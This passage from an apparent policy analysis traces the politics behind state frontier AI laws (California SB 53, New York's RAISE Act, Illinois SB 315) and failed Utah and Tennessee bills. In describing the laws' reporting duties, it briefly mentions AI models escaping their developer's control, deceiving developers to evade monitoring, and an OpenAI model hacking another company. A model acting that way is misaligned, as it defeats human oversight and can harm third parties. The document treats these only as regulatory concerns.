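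Politicians who opposed the ban rarely brought up catastrophe either. A New York state senator did so in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, but only at the end of a list of voters' worries that began with data misuse and bias. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* contains Cantwell's long list of state laws and proposals that she thought the compromise would damage. The list covers robocalls, rent-setting software, election deepfakes and a New York chatbot proposal, but not New York's RAISE Act, which the state's legislature had passed that month, or California's SB 53.

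Groups that worry about catastrophe still helped organize the campaign. Encode (an outside sponsor of SB 53) and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped arrange the state legislators' letter, along with Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Encode was also the first signatory of a June 27 child-safety letter, and the Future of Life Institute signed the June 30 letter. These groups campaigned mostly on their allies' issues. When Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the compromise, it warned about the effect on children's safety laws and the ELVIS Act but did not mention frontier models.

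This may have been good tactics, since Blackburn was the senator the coalition most needed and she cared about children and musicians. But it also let senators vote with the coalition without forming a view on frontier rules.

### How many senators were firmly opposed

The figure of 99 greatly overstates firm opposition to the moratorium. Cruz, its sponsor, had withdrawn the compromise before the vote and stopped defending the moratorium, so other Republicans had little reason to go on record for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. The only senator who voted to keep it was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed Trump's wider bill.

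Reporting on the weeks before the vote suggests a much closer contest. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counted four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who had vocally opposed the provision since the Senate took up the bill. Gross (2025), in *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill’s ‘vote-a-rama’*, named three others as likely votes against it: Josh Hawley (Missouri), Jerry Moran (Kansas) and Ron Johnson (Wisconsin). If those three and Blackburn had joined all 47 Democratic caucus members, an amendment to remove the ban would have passed with 51 votes. Without Blackburn, it would have failed on a 50–50 tie.

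That count is rough. Susan Collins of Maine cosponsored the final amendment, and Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) also thanked two more Republicans, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Adding all three would bring the total to 54. But some senators who disliked a ten-year ban might have accepted a five-year pause with exemptions. Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) reported that Republicans appeared closer to keeping the provision after the deal. Cruz later said his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, also said that hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive, even though he had reason to present the victory as inevitable.

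The coalition probably won because it kept Senator Blackburn's support, or won it back. She said the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and fell short of her own Kids Online Safety Act. Cruz blamed "outside interests." His account is useful because he had no wish to flatter the campaigners, but he also blamed China and did not mention the Republican governors. Others credited their own allies. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas praised Blackburn, while a statement in Office of Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* gives the leading role to Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. Nobody in these accounts credits concern about catastrophic risk.

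Blackburn's reversal is also weak evidence of whether child-safety advocates would stand by frontier laws. They rejected an exemption that they thought would fail to protect their own laws. Cruz did not offer one that would have worked, so it is unclear whether they would have turned it down.

### Which frontier laws each text would have stopped

The House text would have stopped states from enforcing SB 53 and the RAISE Act until 2035. Both laws place documentation and reporting duties on companies because of the AI models they train, and neither exists to make AI easier to deploy. Both rely on civil penalties, so the exception for criminal penalties would not have covered them. A state could have tried to use that exception by making it a crime to break a frontier law, but such a bill would be much harder to pass. SB 53's whistleblower protections might have survived, since they regulate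 how a company treats its employees, though a company could have argued that they were part of a law regulating AI.

The compromise would have treated frontier laws and child-safety laws differently.

| Text | A frontier law such as SB 53 | A chatbot law such as SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| House, ten years | No enforcement in any state | No enforcement in any state |
| Senate fund, ten years | No enforcement in states that took the money | No enforcement in states that took the money |
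| Blackburn–Cruz, five years | No enforcement in states that took the money | The same, unless a court accepted it as a child-safety law without an undue burden on AI |

A frontier AI law could not plausibly have qualified for the new exemption. It applies only to a few AI developers, so it is not generally applicable, and it does not address child safety, deceptive practices or likenesses, the subjects the exemption listed. Gross noted that the draft still banned laws aimed at AI models. Defenders of a chatbot law could at least have argued in court that it qualified, though Cantwell and the child-safety groups expected that argument to fail.

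The compromise might still have done less damage to frontier laws than the House text. If only the new $500 million was at stake, the average state stood to gain about $10 million, and California and New York could have refused it to keep their laws. The groups that signed the June 30 letter predicted that many states with AI laws and healthy budgets would opt out. Most of the few frontier developers do business in California, so SB 53 would have kept most of its effect even if only California had declined. However, Cantwell argued that Lutnick could make states accept the new money as part of their broadband plans. If she was right, a state could have lost its entire broadband grant for keeping a frontier law.

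The most damaging version of the moratorium, a simple national ban, was also the least likely to become law because of the Byrd Rule. The coalition therefore removed a real threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but one or both might have survived without it. Frontier bills were also a small part of what the moratorium threatened. In California alone, The Markup counted 20 existing AI laws and 30 proposals at risk.

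### Permission to regulate

The amendment left states as free to regulate AI as they had been in April. A state could pass a frontier law, as California did three months later with SB 53, or a deepfake law, or do nothing. The amendment itself did not require any company to test a model, report an incident or guard its weights. Because it created no such rule, the four questions about developers, release, future harms and enforcement do not apply to it.

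The coalition also had not agreed on what should come next. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), Blackburn wrote that she wanted states to fill the gap until Congress passed preemptive laws on children's safety, digital replicas and privacy. She did not list frontier models. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* called for a federal floor that left states free to go further. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology told StateScoop that a good federal standard might have justified overriding some state laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was open to a similar trade. He said in MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* that there was room to debate preempting "a targeted set of state AI laws" if Congress also passed a federal framework.

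These positions were compatible as long as Cruz offered states only money. They would conflict once someone in Congress proposed a federal standard, because Carson might accept a ceiling for frontier models that Public Citizen would refuse, and Blackburn might trade away state laws that the other two wanted to keep.

The coalition showed some sign of agreeing on more than blocking the moratorium. In the weeks after the vote, Common Sense Media, Encode, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and well over 100 other organizations wrote to congressional leaders again, opposing any revival of the moratorium and this time describing the rules they wanted. These included audits, testing before and after release, protection for whistleblowers, and liability for developers as well as deployers. Several of these are forms of general oversight capacity, and testing before release would bind the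 companies that train models. But the organizations justified the rules by the need to protect children, so the tests might check for manipulative conversation but not for help with a pathogen. The letter also only made requests. Still, it is better evidence for spillover than anything in the letters sent before the vote.

### The defense bill of December 2025

Null had predicted that the moratorium would return, and it did within five months. In November 2025, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill. Congress passes it every year, so legislators often try to attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own.

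Many of the same opponents objected to preemption in the defense bill. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on November 25, again citing scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions, especially for children and seniors (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). Unions and parents' groups objected again in Demand Progress's letter that month. EFF, a digital-rights group that had opposed the summer's compromise, now opposed preemption in that bill or any other. Matsui (2025) and other House members told leaders that the Senate had already rejected the idea 99–1. That count overstated the Senate's opposition, but it was useful to opponents of preemption because few people would ask how many of the 99 senators had meant their votes.

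Congress passed the defense bill in December without preemption. The coalition's role is harder to establish than in July, because there was no separate vote and no senator publicly abandoned a deal. Unlike a reconciliation bill, the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Republican party would have needed seven votes from the other side. Democrats could therefore have stopped preemption without Blackburn. Party leaders also had a reason not to endanger a bill that funds military priorities both parties support. Matsui and her colleagues had also objected to a planned executive order against state AI laws, but Trump signed one that same month.

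## Who got the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois passed?

Three states passed laws on frontier AI models while Congress argued over whether states could regulate AI. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The three laws share most of their wording. New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) even lists "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits AI may bring to New Yorkers, a phrase evidently taken from California's law. The political history of the three laws is therefore largely about how California's text came to be and why New York and Illinois copied it.

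### What the laws require

Each law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

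New York and Illinois use SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) sets out in the enacted California text:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
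- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot talked sixty teenagers into suicide, one at a time, their deaths would fall outside this definition because they would not come from a single incident. People who campaign about such deaths get nothing directly from these laws.

The laws mainly require large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if the model has them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds. If a company promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a pathogen until its safeguards pass a particular test, and then releases it early, the attorney general can seek a penalty. Another company that promised only to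 consider the test results could lawfully release the same model. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a weak framework harder to hide but doesn't strengthen it.

As with a theft of weights, developers must report a loss of control only once it has killed or injured someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such deception is the only kind of incident that would reach officials before anyone was hurt. Nobody died when an OpenAI model hacked another company in July 2026, so OpenAI would have to report an escape like that only if the model had deceived it in this way.

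The states differ more on deadlines, enforcement and outside checks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours, on the same test |
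| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer that could be fined.

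California's whistleblower section protects employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees who are punished can sue, and once they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Illinois has a similar ban and internal channel, and it also changed its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith reports of violations. New York's act does not cover whistleblowing. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the State Assembly, thought existing labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct, according to MultiState.

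Illinois's main addition is an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires anything comparable.

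But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, including its own framework, and does not have to judge whether the model is safe. Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI Project, helped shape the bill. When Pritzker signed it, Wisor acknowledged to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release something risky.

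Illinois also stops its cities and counties from making their own rules, but only for frontier models, so Chicago could probably still regulate hiring software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the clause more broadly, as preemption of local AI regulation. A similar clause in California overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

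### A veto and a weaker bill

California's legislature had already passed a much stronger bill. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut their models down and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and set up a state board to oversee compliance, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). OpenAI opposed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the matter was urgent but asked for rules grounded in empirical evidence.

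After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Its June 2025 report found growing evidence that AI could assist hacking or biological attacks or escape control, and it adopted "trust but verify" as its principle. Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on the report and dropped SB 1047's shutdown mechanism, release ban and oversight board. He also left out mandatory audits, although the report had called independent risk assessment essential, as MultiState notes. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

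SB 53 passed with votes to spare. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025, the Assembly passed it 59–7 in September, and the Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The May vote is weak evidence of support for frontier rules, because the Assembly only later added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. With those duties included, the bill still got eight more votes in the Senate than the 21 it needed.

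These margins make it unlikely that any one group of supporters supplied the decisive votes. SB 1047 also passed the legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Wiener later won his signature with a weaker bill based on a report from the governor's own working group. If child-safety groups or unions were decisive, it was probably because they persuaded Newsom or helped write a text he would sign, though according to the legislature's account, most of that text came from the working group.

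Newsom had other reasons to sign SB 53. His announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as good for innovation as well as public safety. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, his signing statement called it a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework. He could have wanted California to set that example even if no parents had contacted him.

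### Forty-eight supporters

The California Senate Rules Committee listed 48 supporters of SB 53 in early September 2025. Sorting them by type takes some judgment. Encode, for example, is a youth-led group that works on both child safety and catastrophic risk, but it fits best with the AI safety organizations.

| Kind of supporter | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and catastrophic-risk groups | 16 | Secure AI Project, Encode, Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research |
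| Children's and youth groups | 4 | Common Sense Media, Children's Advocacy Institute |
| Unions | 3 | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California |
| Privacy, technology-accountability and economic-justice groups | 8 | Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action, Economic Security California Action |
| Companies and investors | 6 | Elicit, Scorecard |
| Others | 11 | University of California, California Democratic Party, Indivisible |

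AI safety groups were the largest bloc in the coalition and supplied two of the three outside sponsors. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns mainly on economic issues. The coalition was therefore broader than the small group of people who study catastrophic risk, but it did not include the big civil-rights organizations, such as the ACLU and the NAACP.

The full list of SB 53's supporters and opponents also shows more overlap with the chatbot law, SB 243, than the sponsors' names suggest. Common Sense Media supported SB 53 too, and TechNet opposed it, along with the California Chamber of Commerce and several other business groups. This is decent evidence against a strong form of crowding out. California's child-safety advocates would have had little reason to endorse a frontier bill if they had thought it would make the legislature unwilling to take up other AI bills.

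The University of California and labor unions could have supported SB 53 solely because of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The bill set up a consortium to plan the cluster, which is to be housed at the university if possible. Labor organizations get three of the consortium's 14 seats, and its plan must examine how the cluster can give priority to existing public-sector workers. A union that endorsed the bill for CalCompute would still have helped pass a frontier AI law, but its support would not be evidence about whether concern over present AI harms extends to catastrophic risk.

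The list is also an unreliable record of who supported the final text. In its letter against the bill, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which the enacted law does not use. The sponsors' letter said incident reports would go to the attorney general, but under the law they go to the emergency agency. Both letters were evidently written about earlier versions of the bill. The list of eight opponents also omits Chamber of Progress, although the analysis quotes it at length.

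The list's largest omission is Anthropic, a frontier developer that would have to obey the law. FeedBagel's *Illinois advances frontier AI safety bill to House*, a news digest, links to a report that Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI appears on neither side. To a governor worried about driving AI companies away, one frontier developer's endorsement may have mattered more than those of several dozen nonprofits. The list doesn't show such differences in influence because it gives every name one line.

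### Two child-safety bills on the same desk

SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). Two bills on chatbots and children reached Newsom in the same weeks. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 relied largely on disclosures and safety protocols. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other dangerous behavior. On October 13, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed Padilla's bill and vetoed Bauer-Kahan's, which he feared could amount to a ban on children using such products.

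The people behind the three bills overlapped. Bauer-Kahan presented SB 53 on the Assembly floor, according to LegiScan, and Padilla voted for it in committee and again in the Senate's May vote. The overlap could be spillover, if working on chatbots made them more willing to regulate frontier models. It could equally reflect how few state legislators specialize in technology, because those few will be involved in most AI bills whatever first interested them.

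The legislature passed all three bills, so they did not visibly compete for time. Newsom might have felt freer to veto a strict child-safety bill after signing a frontier law, but the only evidence for this is that he signed the frontier law first.

A simpler explanation is that California's governor applied the same test to both subjects. In 2024 he vetoed a frontier bill that could have stopped companies from releasing a model, and a year later he signed one built on disclosure. In 2025 he also vetoed a chatbot bill that could have kept products away from children and signed a milder one. Supporters of strict rules lost in both fields, even though the child-safety side included Common Sense Media, a well-known organization with a cause few politicians would openly oppose. The child-safety coalition could not save its own preferred bill that year, so we should be cautious about crediting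 it with the frontier law. The evidence from California best fits two separate efforts that involved some of the same people, with one governor deciding how far each could go.

### New York's governor rewrites the bill

New York's sponsors began with a proposal closer to SB 1047. Bores said AI developers should have a safety plan, get a third party to review it, disclose major incidents and not fire employees who flag risks. Legislators removed the outside review and the whistleblower protections before the bill passed. The bill that passed was still stricter than SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one.

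The state senate passed this version 58–1 in June 2025, so a lack of votes was not the obstacle in New York either. Hochul held the bill until December. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments she negotiated with Bores removed the release ban and the coverage of distilled models. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to MultiState.

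Bores kept some provisions that California's law lacks. The 72-hour deadline survived, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's 15 days. The office that large developers fund in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, and it may consider requiring further reports if they would improve safety and transparency. California's Department of Justice estimated, apparently before the text of SB 53 was final, that enforcing the law would require eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not absorb the expense. New York's office is more likely to develop general oversight capacity because it has its own funding and can ask for new kinds of information without new legislation.

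The clearest example of people affected by present harms campaigning for a frontier law also comes from New York. Shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children, wrote to ask her to approve it without changes, but she changed it. Their letter might have helped Bores resist her reported threat to replace the entire bill with California's text, but so might the near-unanimous senate vote.

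The act's sponsor in the state senate, Andrew Gounardes, had also worked on children's online safety, sponsoring New York's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. His record, like Bauer-Kahan's in California, suggests that a legislator can take up both causes.

The bills also had little need to compete for time. New York enacted its companion-chatbot law in a budget bill that Hochul signed in May 2025, a month before the legislature passed the RAISE Act. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* reports that more than half a dozen other AI proposals died when the session ended in June, so any competition among AI bills for floor time that month favored the RAISE Act.

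### Illinois and the eight-bill package

Illinois provides the best evidence of spillover. The Chicago Sun-Times (2026) reported that, late in the 2026 spring session, legislators of both parties wanted AI rules because of cases in which chatbots had pushed troubled teenagers toward self-harm or suicide. The legislators it quoted included Daniel Didech, who soon became the House sponsor of SB 315. He told a hearing that self-regulation by chatbot developers had failed. An earlier Didech bill had covered both children and catastrophic risk, but SB 315 contains only duties concerning frontier AI.

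Illinois Senate Democrats announced SB 315 on May 13 as part of a package of eight bills. Schweikert (2026), in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*, described the package as covering consumer protection, education and transparency. According to Illinois Senate Democrats, Senator Bill Cunningham said it came out of months of hearings and mentioned child safety and data privacy among its aims. Republicans described the package in similar terms. Wilcox (2026), writing to his constituents in *Senate Passes Legislation Focused on AI Transparency and Consumer Protections*, mentioned AI safety standards and AI companions in the same sentence.

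Legislators still voted on SB 315 by itself. It passed the Senate 52–5, with only Republicans against, and the House 110–0. The leaders of both parties in the House cosponsored it, as did John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the other House cosponsors all joined on the day of the House vote, so most of the long list of cosponsors signed on when the bill was already almost certain to pass.

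Curran's support is more informative because he began as a critic. On May 13 he complained in committee that, as far as he could tell, his next-door neighbor could qualify as an auditor. Amendments then spelled out who could conduct an audit and what it had to include. They also delayed some duties to 2028, required large developers to pay fees and clarified that the act gave private citizens no new right to sue. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, traces these amendments to requests from the state emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. No child-safety group, union or civil-rights group appears in this account of the bargaining.

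SB 315's audit requirement most needs explaining, because the California and New York laws both ended up without one. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups, thought audits would be expensive for small companies, although the $500 million revenue threshold exempts nearly all of them. Secure AI, an AI safety group, defended the requirement. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Didech consulted House legal staff and a working group of legislators, and concluded that enough specialist and accounting firms could do the work. As far as the public record shows, Secure AI and the bill's sponsors kept the audit in.

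Anthropic and OpenAI both testified for SB 315. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 two years earlier, but SB 315 required much less of it. Even SB 53's sponsors had described the duties they wanted as minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily. OpenAI also had a reason to want more states to adopt the California model. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the company preferred federal rules, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set a de facto national direction. Legislators estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty reported. A company that already has to comply in California spends little extra if Illinois passes nearly the same law, and gains some protection against harsher laws in other states.

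OpenAI's interests went beyond a common standard. FeedBagel also links to a report that the company supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would limit AI companies' liability for serious societal harm. SB 315 contains no such limit and leaves existing legal claims unchanged.

At the signing, Didech presented catastrophic risk as more than hypothetical, citing a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs." Neither needed the chatbot cases to argue for SB 315, though some of their colleagues had been hearing about those cases all spring.

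Those hearings may have helped the bill most by getting it onto the calendar. Edly-Allen filed the amendment that created SB 315 on May 11, less than three weeks before the session was due to end. The House voted 66–29 to suspend one of its rules on May 25, a committee approved the bill on May 26, and the full House passed it on May 27. Party leaders had to want an AI bill badly to move that fast, and the chatbot deaths gave them a reason to. Although SB 315 was most likely to lose out to more popular causes in that crowded final month, when it shared a package with seven other AI bills, no House member voted against it.

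## What happened to state bills that joined child safety with catastrophic risk?

Illinois's SB 315 did not cover children, but its House sponsor had earlier tried to cover children and catastrophic risk in one bill. In *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*, Pluribus News counted at least four states with such bills in 2026: Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. These bills are the most direct test of whether concern about children can help pass frontier AI duties, because a legislator who wanted the child-protection half had to vote for the other half too, unless someone amended the bill.

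The bills closely resembled each other, and Tennessee's and Illinois's had the same title, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska did not enact theirs, and Illinois enacted frontier duties in a different bill.

### What Utah's HB 286 would have required

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The committee's version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), used California's thresholds for computing power, revenue and catastrophic loss. Each large frontier developer would have had to write, publish and follow a public safety plan. The plan closely resembled California's frontier AI framework, including in letting the developer choose its own thresholds.

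A large frontier developer would have needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million users a month. The developer would have had to explain how it assessed and reduced the risk that the chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, if a person did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress.

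The child-protection duties in Utah's bill applied only to frontier developers. A company that built a companion chatbot on someone else's model would have been exempt, however many teenagers used it. Utah's bill was therefore essentially a frontier law with child-protection duties added, whereas the Tennessee and Nebraska bills also covered large chatbot companies that had never trained a frontier model.

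Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer would have had to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It would also have had to publish a similar summary on child safety before putting a new model into its chatbot. Developers would have had to report both catastrophic-risk and child-safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, on the same deadlines as in California.

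HB 286 had stronger incident-reporting rules than the three frontier laws that passed. Developers would have had to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The loss-of-control wording would probably have required OpenAI to report its model's July 2026 hack of another company.

The whistleblower section was broader than California's. It covered any employee of a frontier developer, not only those who manage critical risks, and it protected reports of dangers to a minor as well as to the public. An employee who won in court could get double back pay. But the employee had to prove retaliation, and the burden of proof did not shift to the company as it does in California.

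Under Utah's H.B. 286, a first violation carried a penalty of up to $1 million, and each later violation up to $3 million. The committee's version added an account for this money, which legislators could give to the attorney general to pay for investigations and outside experts on frontier models. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) estimated the state's costs at $208,000 a year, about a tenth of what California's justice department had expected to spend.

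HB 286 would have built some general oversight capacity, since one office would have received reports about both suicidal teenagers and stolen model weights. It also did well on the four questions about a rule's reach, because it would have bound developers, applied before release, covered severe harms that had not yet happened and sent information to a body with some expertise. Like California's law, it would not have let any official stop a release.

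### A memo from the White House

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 by a vote of 8–0 on January 27, according to a report from the committee's chair (Hawkins, 2026). On February 12, in a one-sentence memo to Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" (*Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026).

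The memo gave no legal objection and suggested no amendment. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* reported that officials had also spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. According to a source, one official told him that nothing he did would satisfy the White House. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the administration had national security concerns but did not explain them, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

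The bill stalled on the House floor in early February, about a week before the memo, so the memo itself may have made little difference. Pressure from Washington could still have stopped the bill, because the private conversations seem to have begun around when it stalled.

Parents campaigned to revive HB 286. Jennie DeSerio, whose son died by suicide after TikTok showed him a stream of videos on the subject, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders with eight other parents. They called the bill "one of the most important AI safety bills in the country," Deseret News reported. The Utah PTA supported it too, and its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) gives reasons that concern children who use chatbots and recommendation systems. The bill's longest list of duties concerned catastrophic risk, so this support is evidence that a child-safety coalition can back frontier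 rules.

Governor Spencer Cox also objected to interference from Washington, but he defended state regulation only for the child safety half of the bill. "It's one thing if we're fighting China, and you're developing your model," he said on February 19, before promising to act against companies that sold sexualized chatbots to children in Utah. PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) reports that he said after the session that he broadly agreed with the federal government. He listed the failure of a separate chatbot bill among his frustrations.

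Legislative leaders also separated child safety from the rest of the bill. House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News that HB 286 "went well beyond protecting kids" and that legislators needed more time to work through the rest. Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* reports that he sympathized with the administration's worry about states telling the federal government what to do on national security. But the bill did not tell the federal government what to do, and it excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

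Cullimore, who had sponsored most of Utah's earlier AI laws, objected that HB 286 departed from the state's approach of regulating particular products rather than the underlying technology. This is some evidence that laws on present harms can make frontier rules harder to pass, since a leading legislator was treating the earlier laws as the pattern for later ones. But Cullimore had also received the White House memo, and an objection based on the state's approach may have been easier to defend in public than deference to the president.

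The House never voted on the bill. According to the Better Utah Institute, which tracks state legislation, the bill went back to the Rules Committee on March 3. The clerk later struck its enacting clause, which formally ends a failed bill.

### Utah's chatbot bill fails too

Fiefia's second bill, HB 438, dealt only with companion chatbots. Legislative leaders backed it, and the White House memo did not mention it. The House approved it 68–1 on February 20, but the Senate rejected it 12–15 on March 5, according to PolicyRisk's *H.B. 438* (2026). Its defeat suggests that the frontier duties were not the only obstacle to protecting children.

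FOX 13 (2026) reported that Utah legislators passed a narrower bill banning nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and LegiScan's *UT HB0276* (2026) records that Cox signed it in March. Neither the combined bill nor the chatbot bill became law that session.

### Tennessee cuts the frontier half

Tennessee's bill, HB 1898, got further. It and its Senate counterpart, SB 2171, would have required public safety plans from large frontier developers and child safety plans from chatbot companies with at least $25 million in revenue. Both groups of companies would have had to report incidents to the attorney general. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows that 15 of the 16 House sponsors were Republicans and that three House panels approved the bill in March with no votes against it.

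The technology trade group NetChoice opposed both halves of the bill. In *Tennessee SB 2171/HB 1898*, a letter to a Senate committee, Bos (2026) argued that the required plans were compelled speech and that a published child safety plan would give plaintiffs' lawyers a standard to sue under. She also warned that the bill could lead to a federal lawsuit. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety, but she wrote that the catastrophic-risk duties fell "well outside" it.

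On April 16 the House voted 92–1 for an amendment from the bill's sponsor, Jason Zachary. It kept the child safety plans and the reports of child safety incidents, but removed the public safety plans and all the other catastrophic-risk duties. The House then passed the amended bill 94–0.

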